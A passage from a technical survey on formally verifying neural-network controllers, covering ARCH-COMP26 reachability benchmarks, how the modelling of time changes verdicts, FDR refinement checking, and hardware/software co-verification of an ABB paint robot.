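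Their own tool, CLIPPER, replaces the network as well as the motion with linear bounds and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. It produced results for 10 of the 12 problems. For a simple car model over 50 steps, it took 79 seconds, while the two exact encodings took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours.

### Sets that contain every reachable state

Most closed-loop tools start with a set of possible states and calculate a set that contains every output the network could produce from them. They then calculate a set that contains every state the robot could reach before the network runs again, and repeat both steps until the time limit. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for that period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the sets can include states the robot cannot reach.

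The crude balancing model shows how quickly the excess can grow. Suppose the lean can be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the network's correction equals the lean. The next lean is 1.5 × lean minus the correction, so its true range is −0.5 to 0.5. A tool that handles the motion and the network separately subtracts a correction between −1 and 1 from a value between −1.5 and 1.5, which gives a range of −2.5 to 2.5. After four steps, the calculated range is about −39 to 39, while the true range is −1/16 to 1/16. Practical tools avoid most of this excess by recording how the correction depends on the lean, or by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

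The developers of these tools compare them every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published the latest results in July 2026, with four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. These are the times for some of the benchmarks whose network sizes they give:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers × nodes | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
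|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car reaches a target | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Rotating body avoids unsafe states | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
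| Spacecraft approaches another | 2 × 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

Together, the tools settled ten of the 12 benchmarks, although they simplified the pilot's reactions in one of these, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Some verdicts were negative; for example, three tools found that an airplane controller violates its specification. No tool solved the spacecraft benchmark, whose safety limit on speed is a nonlinear function of position. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools' verdicts hardly changed.

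All the networks are small, with at most five hidden layers, 1,000 nodes and 12 inputs. Training can affect analysis time more than size does. The two obstacle-avoidance networks are the same size, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one trained in the standard way, on single points, as on the one trained on whole sets of inputs.

The remaining benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, is the most similar to the balancing robot. Only CORA proved it, and only after the range of each of the four starting values was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. The control step is 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second run contains 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the sets grow too much. The balancing robot's software runs every 5 milliseconds, so ten seconds contain 2,000 steps.

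Even a successful result covers only the chosen period. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of such tools, because their errors build up from step to step. If all the states at the end of the period lie inside the starting set, the same proof applies to the next period and every period after it, but this requires very tight sets.

### When the model of the motion changes the verdict

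In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a network must bring a single pendulum's angle below 1 radian within half a second and keep it there until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, but immrax found a violation.

The tools checked different systems. The network is supposed to run every 0.05 seconds, and the motor holds its last setting in between. immrax can't represent this, so it models the network as reacting continuously. Akinwande and colleagues, who also found that the pendulum fails its specification, simplified the same benchmark in another way. They replaced the continuous motion with a series of jumps, calculated as if the speed stayed constant during each step.

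In this example, the network's weights stay the same, and only the treatment of time changes the answer. An engineer using a closed-loop proof therefore has to justify the model of the motion, including how often the software runs, as carefully as an FDR user has to justify the discretised network.

### Event order and concurrency

Closed-loop tools usually treat the software as a function that reads the state and returns a command at fixed times. They therefore miss deadlocks and swapped sensor connections in the real software, as do solvers that check a network alone. Refinement checking can find these mistakes, but it cannot detect that a controller is too weak.

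| Analysis | Network | Motion | Time covered | Surrounding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement check in FDR | discretised | none | unlimited | events, refusals, parallel processes |
| Rounded states | original weights, rounded inputs | exact, for idealised flight | unlimited | a rule that selects the network |
| Finite model of a policy | original | a finite list of states and probabilities | unlimited or fixed | one decision per step |
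| Unrolled copies in whiRL 2.0 | original | limits on successive inputs | k steps, or unlimited by induction | one decision per step |
| Reachable sets | original, with outputs enclosed in sets | differential equations, with solutions enclosed in sets | up to 40 seconds in ARCH-COMP | a fixed control period |

The finite model of a policy could in principle also include the steps of the surrounding program, but every extra variable multiplies the number of states. Adding the robot's motion to an FDR model causes the same growth.

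### Joining the two on a paint robot

One way to combine the approaches is to analyse the hardware with a suitable tool, then add a very simple summary of the result to the software model. *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* does this for the high-voltage controller of the ABB paint robot, which contains no neural network. The software is modelled in RoboChart and the hardware in Simulink, a standard program for simulating control systems. A "platform mapping" specifies how the two models connect. For example, the software counts the 24-volt supply as on when the measured value is between 18 and 24 volts.

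The main requirement is that the actual voltage comes close to the operator's setting within 3 seconds. The researchers calculated from the Simulink model that the hardware settles within 367 milliseconds of a change in its input. The CSP model replaces all the circuits with a process that waits 370 milliseconds and then changes the voltage.

The specification models the waiting in a version of CSP with an extra event, `tock`, which here marks the passage of 2 milliseconds. After the setting changes, it allows at most 1,500 tocks before the voltage matches. Software that froze while time went on would exceed that limit, so in this case even a check on traces alone detects a controller that does nothing.

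FDR confirmed the requirement after visiting 126 million states in about 47 minutes, including the time to build the model. Properties of the software alone needed fewer than 2 million states. The model is this small because it replaces all real numbers with 0, 1 and 2, which stand for 0, 40 and 80 kilovolts. The original requirement allowed an error of 30%, but with only three values it became exact equality.

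The evidence for the hardware summary is weaker than the FDR result. Simulink's verification tool ran for ten days without proving that the voltage settles in time, so the researchers stopped it and searched for violations within a limited number of steps. They found none, even at the tool's maximum of about 2.1 billion steps. The search used only three input voltages, 0, 5 and 10, so it does not justify the paper's claim that the result holds for the real hardware, whose range of 0 to 10 volts also includes the voltages between them. The claim may still be correct, because the fitted model of the hardware is linear, but showing that would need a separate argument.

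An engineer could divide the work on the balancing robot in a similar way. A closed-loop tool would have to prove that the lean stays within its limit as long as every correction arrives within 5 milliseconds and differs from the control law by at most 0.085. FDR could check the timing, and Marabou has already checked the tolerance. However, a single delay can represent the paint robot's hardware because that hardware settles by itself once its input stops changing. The balancing robot falls over without corrections, so its motion has no equally simple summary.
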